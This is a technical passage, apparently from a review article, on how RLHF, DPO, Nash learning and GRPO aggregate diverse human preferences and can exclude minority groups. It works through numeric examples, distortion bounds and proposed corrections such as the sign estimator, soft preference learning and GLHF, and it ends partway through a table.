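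Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they want information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This is slightly better for the majority but much worse for the students who need the money.

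The Borda count underweights strong preferences because it replaces each person's values with ranks. If raters make no mistakes, a response's Borda count is the fraction of responses that a person likes less, averaged over people. For a low-income student, the grant information may be the best of a hundred responses by a huge margin, but it ranks only one place above the second best. Ignoring intensity can also be an advantage, according to the paper, since it would be dangerous to cater to whoever has the most extreme preferences.

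Borda count can choose a different response than majority rule, which sometimes protects a minority. In another of their examples, response a has a value of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest. Response b has a value of 3 for 90% and 1 for the others, and response c has a value of 2 for everybody. Response a has the highest average value (6, against 2.8 for b and 2 for c) and beats each of the others 60% to 40%. But b beats c 90% to 10%, which gives b the most wins in total, so the reward model ranks b first. This mistake benefits the 40% who get nothing from a.

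Shirali and colleagues show that the same tendency can produce an answer that is only a minority's first choice. In their example, three groups of equal size rate short, medium and long summaries. The first group values them at 0, 1 and 4, the second at 4, 1 and 0, and the third at 0, 1 and 0. Short and long summaries average 1.33 and medium ones average 1, but the medium summary ranks first because it wins 50.3% of its comparisons against each of the other two.

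The ranking also depends on how often developers show each alternative. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, one group values three responses at 6, 1 and 4, and a second group of equal size values them at 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average value. The reward model ranks it above the first when the third response makes up 2% of the sampled alternatives, but below the first when that share rises to 4%. The groups' preferences are the same in both cases, and collecting more data doesn't fix the problem. A developer can therefore change which group gets its favourite by including a few more examples of a response that neither group likes best.

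The same sensitivity appeared in rewards estimated from a Pew survey in which 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. The Borda count ranked first an option that every political group ranked second or third, and a moderate change in the sampling put a different option first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled training orders responses correctly by average value if the hidden differences between people behave like random noise around that average, with the same distribution for every response and independently from one response to the next. A group with a shared taste breaks this condition, because its members like the same kinds of response. Borda count also gives groups a reason to misreport, because a group can help its favourite by claiming to dislike the strongest rival more than it does.

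### Noisy choices carry information about strength

Suppose 70% of people value response A at 0.6 and response B at 0.5, while the other 30% value A at 0 and B at 1. The average value is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 for A and 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.65 for B. But A wins 70% of the comparisons if raters always choose the response they value more.

Real raters are less consistent, and they are least consistent when they care little. With rater decisiveness s, a person picks A with probability σ(s × (value of A − value of B)):

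| Rater decisiveness (s) | Majority picks A | Minority picks A | All raters pick A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50.2% | 47.5% | 49.4% |
| 1 | 52.5% | 26.9% | 44.8% |
| 3 | 57.4% | 4.7% | 41.6% |
| 10 | 73.1% | 0.0% | 51.2% |
| 20 | 88.1% | 0.0% | 61.7% |
| No mistakes | 100% | 0% | 70% |

At s = 1, B wins, as it should. The majority is nearly indifferent, so its choices are close to coin flips and mostly cancel, while the minority picks B almost three times out of four. When choices are this noisy, the logistic curve is nearly straight, and the pooled share is roughly 0.5 plus s/4 times the difference in average value. At s = 10, the minority picks B almost every time, so its share for B can barely rise further, but the majority is still becoming more consistent. A takes the lead at about s = 9.2. Raters who answer more carefully therefore make the pooled result worse for the minority.

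All of this assumes that the two groups are equally decisive. If the majority rates with s = 10 and the minority with s = 1, perhaps because its members are tired or find the instructions unclear, A wins 59% of the comparisons. If the two are reversed, B wins 63%, even though the groups' values are the same. According to *MixDPO*, most methods assume equal reliability. Such methods would treat the minority's fatigue as a lack of interest. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask more broadly whether standard alignment methods satisfy users even on average.

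### Why choices between two responses hide groups

Developers could correct for intensity if they knew which groups existed and what each one wanted, but pooled comparisons generally don't contain this information. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two imaginary populations in which everyone values response A at 0. In the first, half the people value response B at 3 and half at −1, so B is better on average. In the second, half value B at 1 and half at −3, so A is better on average. If raters make no mistakes, each response wins half the comparisons in both populations, so no algorithm that sees only the comparisons can pick the better response in both.

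Noise separates these two populations, because B wins 61% of the comparisons in the first and 39% in the second when s = 1. But noise doesn't separate all populations. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, consider two camps of equal size with exactly opposite tastes, each choosing according to Bradley-Terry. If one camp prefers a response with probability σ(t), the other prefers it with probability σ(−t), which is 1 − σ(t), so the average is one half whatever t is. If each person supplies only one comparison, two camps with strong preferences, two with weak preferences and a population of indifferent people all produce the same distribution of data, even with a million people.

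A choice among three responses can tell these populations apart. Suppose one camp scores short, medium and long answers at −3, 0 and 3, and the other camp scores them at 3, 0 and −3:

| What each rater sees | Two opposed camps | Indifferent crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Any two of the answers | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% |
| Short, medium and long | 47.6%, 4.7%, 47.6% | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% |

The medium answer is nobody's favourite, so it almost never wins a three-way choice in the divided population. Two-way choices don't reveal this, because whichever camp dislikes the alternative votes for the medium answer.

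Chidambaram and colleagues take from econometrics the general theorem that if an unlimited number of people each choose once among three or more responses, their choices determine the whole distribution of tastes. The theorem assumes that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features and that their choices follow the three-way version of Bradley-Terry. Extreme tastes must be rare enough, and the responses must vary in every relevant direction. People's tastes must also be unrelated to what they are shown, which is not the case if different groups rate different kinds of prompt.

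A theorem about unlimited data doesn't guarantee good results from a finite dataset. The paper's simulation used three personality types, two of them exact opposites, with one choice per user. Models were then trained to discover the types. For each of the opposite types, the best model predicted choices with 58% accuracy after training on three-way choices, compared with 52% and 55% after two-way choices. Training on the true type labels, with plenty of data, gave 76% and 77%. Adding a third option therefore improved accuracy, but most of the gap between inferring the types and being given them remained.

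Another solution is to collect many comparisons from each person and record who made them. Even two per person would separate the camps from the indifferent crowd, because a camp member who picks the long answer over the short one will almost certainly do so again, while an indifferent person repeats the choice half the time. Working out one person's full taste could take thousands of comparisons, because there must be at least as many varied comparisons as features. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) avoids the problem by keeping each party's comparisons labelled throughout training, but the developer must know the parties beforehand.

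The ICML 2026 paper *Position* adds an estimate of how much within-group error a good overall fit can hide. It simulates two groups with opposing preferences over five attributes and fits one Bradley-Terry model to both. The model's coefficients are close to zero, so it predicts that everyone is nearly indifferent. Its mean squared error is 0.008 on the pooled preferences but 0.06 to 0.07 within each group, or typical errors of about 9 and 25 percentage points. In a second simulation, the ratio of within-group error to pooled error rises from 1.08 to 4.32 as the groups' preferences diverge.

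The same paper asks researchers to disclose which subgroups their data contains, what they infer about preferences within each subgroup, how much the data leaves undetermined, and how far their conclusions depend on the mixture of groups they assumed. The last disclosure matters most here, because the assumed mixture determines the conclusion when several mixtures fit the data equally well. It is relevant, for example, to a method that Halpern and colleagues describe, which fits a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the pooled data. The set preserves disagreement, but the models in it need not correspond to real groups.

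Siththaranjan and colleagues try to detect hidden disagreement without naming the groups. Their reward model gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one. They tested it on data from the AI company Anthropic, in which some comparisons reflect helpfulness and others harmlessness. Differences between responses accounted for 89% of the estimated variation in scores when the model was trained on only the helpfulness data, 77% with only the harmlessness data, and 53% with both. A low figure is a warning that something is missing from the data, but it doesn't show who disagrees with whom.

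### Learning the average when the groups are known

Shirali and colleagues ask what a developer should aim for when people of distinct types must share one policy. They prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of the types' rewards gives a definite answer. Comparisons determine each type's rewards only up to a constant, so any other way of combining the rewards of a single response can give different results from the same data.

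Under the max-min objective, adding a constant to one type's values can change which response wins, even though that type's choices stay the same. Suppose one type values two responses at 1 and 0, and another values them at 0.2 and 0.8. The lowest values for the two responses are 0.2 and 0, so the first response wins. If we add 1 to both of the first type's values, the lowest values become 0.2 and 0.8, and the second response wins. Developers who want to protect the worst-off group therefore have to fix a zero point first. Chidambaram and colleagues do this by using a form of the alignment gap, in which any constant cancels.

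Among weighted sums, Shirali and colleagues recommend the plain average over users. Standard training doesn't maximise this average, and no method can learn it from anonymous comparisons. They propose an approximate correction to DPO that needs only a second comparison from the same person for each data point. If every type judges every pair, there is a loss that leads to the correct policy given enough data, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. They prove that no loss for training the policy directly can use the remaining pairs and keep this guarantee.

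The cases of agreement are the informative ones because of the Bradley-Terry formula, which makes a rater's odds of preferring one response e raised to the difference in reward. The odds that all raters pick A rather than all picking B are the product of their individual odds, so the differences in reward add up. In the earlier example, a panel of ten raters in proportion to the population has seven from the majority and three from the minority. With s = 1, the differences add up to 7 × 0.1 − 3 × 1 = −2.3. Unanimous panels therefore choose B over A by about ten to one, which agrees with the average values.

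This requires much more data, though, because only about one panel in 430 is unanimous at s = 1. At s = 10, where the ordinary pooled vote wrongly favours A, unanimous panels still choose B, but only about one panel in 9,800 is unanimous. Shirali and colleagues conclude that using data efficiently while also reaching the correct policy requires a separate reward model for each type, which takes extra training and storage.

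### The sign estimator

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, propose a cheaper fix that needs neither groups nor rater identities. They begin with the way pooled training treats decisive raters. If the differences between the features of two responses follow a normal distribution, the pooled fit points in the direction of

average over raters of m × (the rater's own coefficients)

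where m is the average of q(1 − q) over pairs, and q is the rater's probability of picking the first response. For a rater who is torn, q(1 − q) is 0.25. For one who is 99% sure, it is about 0.01. The authors conclude that training ignores the most decisive raters in the limit, but this goes too far. As a rater's preferences get stronger, m shrinks while the coefficients grow, and under the same normal distribution their product levels off at a positive constant. A rater whose score differences are typically 10 points pulls about 1.9 times as hard as one whose differences are typically 1 point. Strong preferences are capped, which is still a serious distortion if the aim is to maximise average value.

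The sign estimator replaces the ordinary loss, which fits the percentage of raters who prefer each response, with one that depends only on whether the response the rater chose gets the higher score. The learned reward therefore agrees with the majority on as many comparisons as possible. Aouad and colleagues prove that this recovers the correct order by average value if people's tastes are symmetric, meaning that for everyone who departs from the average in one direction, someone else departs equally far in the other. The majority then always prefers the response with the higher average value. However, learning is slow because the error falls with the cube root of the amount of data, so halving it takes eight times as many comparisons.

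*The Sign Estimator* tests the method by having GPT-4o-mini imitate 200 people from their survey answers and judge 43,834 pairs of responses. Standard training got the population's average preference wrong on 12% of pairs, and the sign estimator on 8%. The sign estimator also did better than an algorithm from Chakraborty and colleagues that sorts raters into two, three or five groups. These results are encouraging because the simulated tastes did not satisfy the symmetry assumption, but two simulated people typically differed by only 10 percentage points on a pair. The 2026 version of the paper also reports better predictions on real human feedback.

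These tests measure agreement with the average, so they don't show how the worst-served group fares. In the example with responses a, b and c, the sign estimator correctly puts a first, because a beats both b and c 60% to 40%. This raises average value, but the 40% who get nothing from a lose b.

The sign estimator also does not help a minority with intense preferences that loses the vote on a particular pair. Consider the population in which 70% value A at 0.6 and B at 0.5, while 30% value A at 0 and B at 1. Its preferences are far from symmetric, since the majority prefers A by 0.1 and the minority prefers B by 1. At s = 10, A wins 51% of the comparisons, and the sign estimator ranks A first, as ordinary training does.

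## Theorems on training the model against that reward

Training against a reward model that reproduces the pooled preference exactly can still produce a policy that almost never gives a large group its preferred answer. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* isolates this second loss by assuming a perfect reward model and studying only the training that follows. The KL penalty and the reference model determine how much a minority loses at this stage.

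### How a small KL penalty magnifies a majority

If a share p of the comparisons favours response y₁ over y₂, the reward model's score for y₁ is higher by log(p/(1 − p)). Putting this lead into the exact solution for the policy gives

π(y₁)/π(y₂) = [π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂)] · (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

The policy's odds are therefore the reference model's odds times the preference odds raised to the power 1/β. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove this and note that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. Training then raises the preference odds to somewhere between the 10th and the 100th power. The table shows how often the policy gives the minority's response if the reference model gives both responses equally often:

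| Raters' split | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 to 49 | 49% | 48% | 40% | 1.8% |
| 60 to 40 | 40% | 31% | 1.7% | practically 0 |
| 80 to 20 | 20% | 5.9% | 0.0001% | practically 0 |

When two groups have firm and opposite tastes, the minority needs 5% of the raters at β = 1 to keep its answer in at least 5% of responses, about 43% at β = 0.1 and about 49% at β = 0.01. At the low end of the usual range of β, then, almost any group smaller than half the raters is excluded when we measure exclusion by the model's answers.

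The largest group benefits even if it is not a majority. Suppose 40%, 35% and 25% of people favour three different answers, and the scores are the logarithms of those shares. At β = 0.1, the policy gives the first answer 79% of the time, the second 21% and the third less than 1%.

This concentration is sometimes useful. Slocum and colleagues point out that raters disagree 37% of the time in the Anthropic dataset they used, and that other researchers attribute much of this to random error. If a minority of votes are mistakes, a policy that follows the majority corrects them. Mistakes and sincere dissent have the same effect in the formula, because both enter only through p.

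### What the reference model contributes

At β = 1, the policy's odds are the reference odds times the preference odds, so lopsided reference odds can outweigh the raters' preferences. If the reference odds are 99 to 1 for the minority's response and raters split 60 to 40 for the majority's, the policy's odds of giving the majority's response are 1.5/99, and it appears about 1.5% of the time. At β = 0.1 it appears 37% of the time, and at β = 0.01 almost always. If the reference odds are instead 99 to 1 for the majority's response, the minority's response appears less than 1% of the time even at β = 1.

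*On the Algorithmic Bias* calls the extreme form preference collapse. Its experiments suggest that lopsided references are common. The researchers generated two responses to each prompt with the language models Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference model's relative probability for one of the two responses was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were spread much more evenly. The researchers suspect response length is part of the reason. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so if each token has a probability of about one half, ten extra tokens make a response about a thousand times less likely.

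That explanation also limits what we can infer about groups from the measurement. Many different wordings would satisfy people who want caveats. If a thousand such wordings are each a thousandth as likely as one short direct answer, the reference model gives the two kinds of answer equally often, even though comparing any one of those wordings with the direct answer suggests a large imbalance. To find out whether a group is excluded, a researcher has to add up the probabilities of all the responses that would satisfy it.

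Stopping training early reduces the reference model's effect but does not remove it, because training still moves the policy toward a biased target. Replacing the KL penalty with another divergence from the same family does not remove the effect either.

### Two ways to keep the minority's answer

Both papers attribute the exclusion to the KL penalty, yet without the penalty the policy would always give the majority's preferred answer. The penalty rewards responses that are likely under the reference model, and it also rewards entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability. A small β weakens both rewards, and the weaker entropy reward is what increases the majority's lead.

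The remedy in *On the Algorithmic Bias* drops the reference model from the penalty and rewards entropy at full strength:

maximise over π: average of r(x, y) − log π(y | x)

The solution gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r(x, y)), so a 60 to 40 split among raters becomes a 60 to 40 split in the answers, regardless of the reference model's probabilities. In practice, the plain version ruined OPT-1.3B's fluency. Its perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to the text it writes, was 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard training. This happened because meaningless strings vastly outnumber meaningful ones, and the reward model gives them some probability too. The researchers therefore applied the new penalty only to responses that are reasonably likely under the reference model, and kept the ordinary penalty for the rest.

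They tested this version on a public dataset of human preferences by measuring the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the trained model's choices and the reward model's. The divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. A value of 1.57 is still high, since a model that gives 99% probability to a response to which the reward model gives 20% scores about 1.54. The test also uses the reward model's preferences as the target, so it cannot detect a group that the reward model itself misrepresents.

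Slocum and colleagues keep the reference model but give entropy its own weight, h. For two responses, the solution is

π(y₁)/π(y₂) = [π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂)]^(β/h) · (p/(1 − p))^(1/h)

If h equals β, this is standard training. If h is 1, the preference odds keep their original size, and a small β reduces the reference model's influence. With h at 1 and β at 0.1, the majority's response in the 99 to 1 example appears 49% of the time instead of 1.5%.

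They trained Mistral-7B with DPO and with their own method, soft preference learning. When asked for very short stories about a doctor, the DPO model kept giving the doctor the same name. Raising the sampling temperature, the usual way to get more varied text, produced many strings that were not words. Soft preference learning gave similar variety with much less damage to the text. It also solved more difficult mathematics problems when allowed several attempts, because the attempts differed.

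However, quality fell when h was high, and the best results came from settings between standard training and full proportionality. The story example uses an h of twice β. If β is 0.1, that raises the minority's response in a 60 to 40 split from 1.7% to about 12%, a large improvement but still far from 40%.

### When the same people lose every time

How often a group loses across many prompts depends on whether the same people are outvoted each time. If the policy always gives the majority's answer, as it nearly does when β is small, a persistent minority of 40% never gets the answer it prefers. If three groups of equal size instead take turns being outvoted by the other two, each loses on only a third of the prompts.

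The following table gives the share of prompts on which a member of each group gets the preferred answer:

| Population | Majority's answer always | Answers in proportion to votes |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent 60% majority | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Permanent 40% minority | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Each of three groups taking turns | 0.67 | 0.56 |

When groups take turns being in the minority, every group does better if the model follows the majority on each prompt than if it answers in proportion to the groups' shares. When the same group is always in the minority, following the majority instead of answering proportionally means that two fifths of the prompts get the majority's preferred answer rather than the minority's. A remedy that preserves minority answers on every prompt can therefore make all groups worse off in one population and keep a group from being excluded in another.

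The vote totals are the same whether one third of people are always in the minority or three equal groups take turns being the minority. Both populations split 67 to 33 on every prompt, so training produces the same policy for both.

A persistent minority might gladly give way on most prompts to get what it wants on the few it cares about most. Standard training won't produce that trade, because the best policy for each prompt depends only on that prompt's scores, and comparisons contain little information about how much people care.

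### Nash learning and majority cycles

Nash learning from human feedback trains directly on votes instead of the single score. It treats alignment as a game between two policies. Each responds to the same prompt, and a policy's payoff is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers its response. The goal of training is an equilibrium, a policy that wins at least half the time against any opponent. Voting theorists call this a maximal lottery, as Cai and Zheng (2026) explain in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*.

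If one response beats every other response in a majority vote, the equilibrium policy gives that response every time. In the mortgage example, it always answers directly, and would even if the split were 51 to 49. A persistent minority is no better off than under reward maximisation.

The policy mixes responses when majorities form a cycle, a situation known as Condorcet's paradox. Suppose three groups rank three responses as follows:

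| Group | Share of people | Ranking | How often the policy gives its favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | A, B, C | 60% |
| 2 | 35% | B, C, A | 10% |
| 3 | 20% | C, A, B | 30% |

A beats B by 65 to 35, B beats C by 80 to 20, and C beats A by 55 to 45, so each response loses to one of the others. The equilibrium gives A 60% of the time, B 10% and C 30%, and every response wins exactly half the votes against this mixture. These shares are far from proportional to group size. Group 2 is almost twice as large as group 3, but its favourite appears a third as often, because A beats B by 30 points while C beats A by only 10.

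Developers usually add a KL penalty here too. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, give the resulting policy as

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(W(y)/β) / Z

where W(y) is the probability that y beats a response drawn from the policy itself. With two responses, the difference between the two values of W is always p − 0.5. For a 60 to 40 split and an even reference model, it is 0.1, so at β = 0.1 the policy still gives the minority's response 27% of the time, compared with 1.7% under reward-based training.

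This doesn't make Nash learning inherently gentler. It uses win rates, which lie between 0 and 1, while standard RLHF uses the reward model's scores, which have no limit. Near an even split, the difference in scores is about four times the difference in win rates, so Nash learning at β = 0.025 produces nearly the same policy as standard RLHF at β = 0.1. Studies that compare the two methods at the same β therefore apply penalties of different strengths.

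Cai and Zheng propose training the model to offer several answers, from which the user picks one. An ordinary Nash policy gains nothing from offering several answers if it produces the same majority favourite each time. They prove that a model can be trained to give k answers so that, against any rival's single answer, the user likes at least one of the k as much with probability at least k/(k + 1). They also prove that no method can guarantee a higher probability in general.

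In Cai and Zheng's equilibrium for two answers and a 60 to 40 split, the model answers directly 55% of the time. A user who wants caveats then gets at least one answer with caveats in 70% of pairs, and a user who wants directness gets at least one direct answer in 80%. Users have to choose between the two answers, although Cai and Zheng suggest that a small model could predict their choice.

### How much average welfare can be lost?

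Win rates are not welfare, and a method can win every vote while making people worse off on average. To bound this loss, Gölz and colleagues apply distortion to the whole population and take the worst case over all possible preferences. They assume that people's utilities lie between 0 and 1, that raters choose according to Bradley-Terry with decisiveness s, and that each person supplies one comparison. The lowest worst-case distortion any method can then guarantee is

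(s/2) · (e^s + 1)/(e^s − 1)

Nash learning attains the bound with enough data, even when the policy must stay close to a reference model. The bound is 1.08 at s = 1, 2.07 at s = 4 and 5.0 at s = 10.

The bound comes from the curve that turns differences in utility into votes. For a tiny difference in utility, the expected margin of votes grows at a rate of s/2 per unit. A person with the largest possible difference, 1, contributes a margin of (e^s − 1)/(e^s + 1), which can't exceed one vote. Dividing s/2 by that margin gives the bound, so it measures how much more a unit of utility counts when it is spread in small amounts across many people than when one person has all of it.

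Suppose s is 4, and 84% of people value response A at 0.1 and B at 0, while the other 16% value A at 0 and B at 1. A wins 50.6% of the comparisons, so Nash learning without a KL penalty always gives A. Average welfare is then 0.084, compared with 0.16 if the model always gave B. The distortion is 1.9, which is within the bound.

The 16%, though, get nothing when they could have had everything, and the guarantee permits this. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that Gölz and colleagues measure the loss in aggregate, which doesn't show who bears it.

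The distortion of standard RLHF can be much higher, growing exponentially with s. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026), in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, trace that result to a mismatch between the model that generates the responses raters compare and the model that the KL penalty pulls the policy towards. They analyse a version of RLHF that caps extreme scores. If the two models match, the distortion of this version grows only in proportion to s, the best possible rate up to a constant factor. If they don't, the distortion grows roughly with s · B in a typical range of penalties, where B is an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for the same response.

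According to a plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, diverse preferences alone do not usually make RLHF break down, and the loss is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. This is a substantial correction, and developers can act on it by collecting comparisons on responses from the reference model itself. But B may be large for long texts. If two models differ by just 5% in the probability of each token, always in the same direction, a 200-token response has a log ratio of almost 10.

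The defence also concerns average usefulness only. A model can be a good utilitarian aligner by this standard and exclude a small group completely.

### A guarantee for each named group

Groupwise learning from human feedback (GLHF), the October 2026 method that Brodkey and colleagues tested on coffee ratings, applies the guarantee to the groups rather than to the population as a whole. It assumes the model has data on which groups a user belongs to, for instance from account settings.

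GLHF keeps a mix of responses and a weight for each named group. A user gets a weighted average of the mixes of all the groups that include them. During training, each comparison updates the mix and weight of each of the rater's groups. The finished policy is the average of the policies from all the rounds. Brodkey and colleagues prove that, with enough data, its distortion for every named group is at most the bound that Gölz and colleagues proved for the population. The guarantee is stronger if the members of a group agree. When nearly all of them share a favourite response, and the KL limit allows the policy to give it every time, the group's distortion approaches 1. In the example above, naming the 16% as a group would let them have B while the others keep A.

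Small groups need far more data because the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of raters from the group. The error is the largest margin by which any fixed mix could beat the policy in a vote within the group. With four responses, six groups, the coffee study's KL limit and 95% confidence, the full formula requires about 190,000 comparisons to reduce this margin to 10 points for the whole population, and about 20 million to do so for a group that makes up 1% of it. The coffee study had about 3,000 raters for each training run, so the theorem explains little of its good results, which come from how the method behaves in practice.

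The study used six overlapping groups, including ones based on age, gender and coffee expertise. A second study used ratings by Claude Haiku 4.5, which played sixteen personas and judged six answers to the question of why the sky is blue. The table shows the average distortion of the worst-served group:

| Method | Coffee ratings | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
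| GLHF without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Untrained, even mix | 1.12 | 1.74 |

The last row for coffee is the most worrying, because training on everybody's votes raised average welfare but left the worst-served group worse off than it was without training. In the other study, the untrained mix did badly partly because two of the six answers were factually wrong, so training helped even the group it served worst.

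These distortions are fairly low for every method, partly because the KL limit in the experiments kept every policy, including the benchmark, from serving one coffee more than about 73% of the time. The raters in this comparison made no mistakes, a case in which the theoretical bound is infinite. With noisier raters (s = 4), the coffee distortions were similar, at 1.09 for GLHF and 1.27 for Nash learning.

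### How GRPO weights groups

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1-Zero model, introduces another kind of weighting. The "group" in its name is a batch of responses to one prompt, not a group of people. For each response in the batch, GRPO computes an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the batch) / (standard deviation of rewards in the batch)

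Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Vojnovic and Yun show that in a batch of two, the division gives the higher-scoring response an advantage of 1 and the other −1, however close their scores are. When a pooled reward model supplies the scores, the size of the majority therefore doesn't affect the advantages. They also find that GRPO's penalty differs from the usual one, so the policy training converges to doesn't follow the power law.

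When the reference model gives two responses equal probability, under the paper's equations a model trained with GRPO gives the lower-scoring response about 2% of the time with batches of two, and 0.04% with very large batches. These figures assume β = 0.04, the reported default in a widely used Hugging Face training library, and are the same whether raters split 51 to 49 or 99 to 1. With a 51 to 49 split, standard RLHF at the same β would give the minority's response 27% of the time. GRPO aggregates preferences in the same way as RLHF if developers leave out the division by the standard deviation of rewards and use the ordinary KL penalty.

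GRPO can also treat groups unequally when the model is told about each user and tries to please that user. Different groups then no longer compete for one answer, but they still compete to shape the same network. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, consider a reward of 1 if a response satisfies the user and 0 if it doesn't. If a group's pass rate is ρ, the standard deviation of its rewards is √(ρ(1 − ρ)). A passing response has an advantage of √((1 − ρ)/ρ), and a failing one has −√(ρ/(1 − ρ)). The average size of the advantage, ignoring its sign, is

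ρ · √((1 − ρ)/ρ) + (1 − ρ) · √(ρ/(1 − ρ)) = 2√(ρ(1 − ρ))

GRPO therefore weights groups by the square root of the pass rate times the failure rate. Groups with pass rates of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5 produce signals of 0.60, 0.60 and 1.00, even if they supply equal amounts of data. The hard-to-please group, with a pass rate of 0.1, needs the most improvement but gets less of the training than the group at 0.5.

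Dividing by the standard deviation narrows the difference between the groups' signals, although Wang, Peters and colleagues blame the normalisation for that difference. Without the division, the three signals would be 0.18, 0.18 and 0.50, so the middle group's would be 2.8 times as strong as the others' instead of 1.7 times.

Their correction, P-GRPO, replaces the batch's average and standard deviation with running values for the user's preference group. By their formula, this changes nothing on average if each batch resembles the group's history, and the signals stay at 0.60, 0.60 and 1.00. It helps when a batch is unusual. For example, if the pass rate is 0.1, 43% of batches of eight contain only failures. Every response in such a batch has the same reward, so GRPO provides no training signal, while P-GRPO still discourages all eight responses.

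In a test on film recommendations, the team sorted users into clusters and trained Qwen3-8B to predict which film each user would watch next. Accuracy rose from 71.9% with GRPO to 75.7% with P-GRPO. The accuracy gap between the best-served and worst-served clusters fell only from 12.5 to 11.3 percentage points, so P-GRPO mainly improved the average. A rival method that infers users' hidden preferences was nearly as accurate, at 75.3%, but its gap was 23.2 points. P-GRPO lost its advantage when the team assigned users to clusters at random, so the correction depends on clusters that reflect real differences in taste.

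## A computed model in which groups fall to near-zero weight

In the theorems so far, groups mostly lose influence because other people outvote them. In *LLM Active Alignment*, Wang and colleagues describe how even the largest group can end up with almost no weight because its answers differ too much from everyone else's.

The paper treats several language models on a social media platform as players in a game, gives each one a formula for what it gains by following a particular group, and computes where their choices settle. It doesn't study training on pooled comparisons.

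### What each model chooses

Each model's move in the game is a set of influence weights for the mixture of group models. A weight of 0.05 means that the group's own model generates one answer in twenty. Wang and colleagues chose this setup because a game in which a move could be any possible text is too large to solve, while a set of five or six weights is small and easy to interpret.

Write w_g for the weight a model gives to group g, and W_g for the total weight that all the other models give to that group. The model's payoff is

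k_A · (sum over g of a_g w_g) − k_I · (sum over g and h of C_gh w_g w_h) − k_D · (sum over g of W_g w_g)

The three coefficients describe what the platform rewards. The coefficient k_A is the reward for attention. Because a_g is the group's share of the population, a model reaches more people by following larger groups. If the platform rewarded only attention, every model would put all its weight on the largest group.

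The coefficient k_I penalises inconsistency. For two different groups, C_gh is the discrepancy between their models' answers, which is zero if the models always answer alike. The entry for a group with itself, C_gg, measures the group's discordance and is the sum of its discrepancies with all the other groups.

The coefficient k_D rewards diversity by penalizing a model for following the same groups as competing models. Multiplying all three coefficients by the same number doesn't change the models' choices, so only the ratios between the coefficients matter.

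### Where the choices settle

A Nash equilibrium is a set of mixtures in which no model can raise its payoff by changing its own weights while the others keep theirs. To find one, consider what a model gains by moving a sliver of weight onto group g. The gain per unit of weight is

k_A a_g − 2k_I · (sum over h of C_gh w_h) − k_D W_g

If this gain were higher for one of the model's groups than for another, the model could raise its payoff by shifting weight to the group with the higher gain. At the model's best mixture, the gain is therefore the same, λ, for every group with positive weight. It is no more than λ for a group with zero weight, so giving that group weight would not raise the payoff. The consistency penalty grows with the square of the weights, which makes the payoff concave, so any mixture that meets these conditions is the model's best reply.

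Wang and colleagues prove that if all M models give every group some weight, they must all choose the same mixture. The other models' total weight on group g is then (M − 1)w_g, and the condition becomes

k_A a_g − 2k_I · (sum over h of C_gh w_h) − (M − 1)k_D w_g = λ

There is one such equation for each group, and the requirement that the weights add up to one fixes λ. In matrix form the solution is

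w = (2k_I C + (M − 1)k_D · Id)⁻¹ (k_A a − λ1)

where Id is the identity matrix and 1 is a list of ones. The uniqueness proof fails only at a finite number of ratios between k_D and k_I.

This is called the interior equilibrium because every weight is above zero. Sometimes the formula gives a negative weight, which means no interior equilibrium exists and the equilibria lie on the boundary, where at least one weight is exactly zero. Wang and colleagues describe a numerical method for finding these boundary equilibria that adds a small reward for spreading the weights out, searches for mixtures at which the gains balance, and shrinks the reward towards zero. Their experiments focus on the interior formula.

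### Three groups, the largest of them discordant

In an invented example, groups P and Q each make up 30% of the population, and group R makes up 40%. P and Q answer almost alike, with a discrepancy of 0.1, while R has a discrepancy of 0.5 with each of them. P and Q each have a discordance of 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, and R has a discordance of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0. Both k_A and k_D are 1.

P and Q have the same size and the same discrepancies, so they get the same weight, x, and R gets z = 1 − 2x. Setting the gain from P equal to the gain from R gives

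0.3 − k_I(1.4x + z) − (M − 1)x = 0.4 − k_I(2x + 2z) − (M − 1)z

Substituting x = (1 − z)/2 and solving for z gives

z = [0.1 + 0.5(M − 1) − 0.3k_I] / [1.5(M − 1) + 0.7k_I]

If the result is below 0, the weight is 0, and if it is above 1, the weight is 1. The table gives R's weight for one, two and eleven models:

| k_I | M = 1 | M = 2 | M = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
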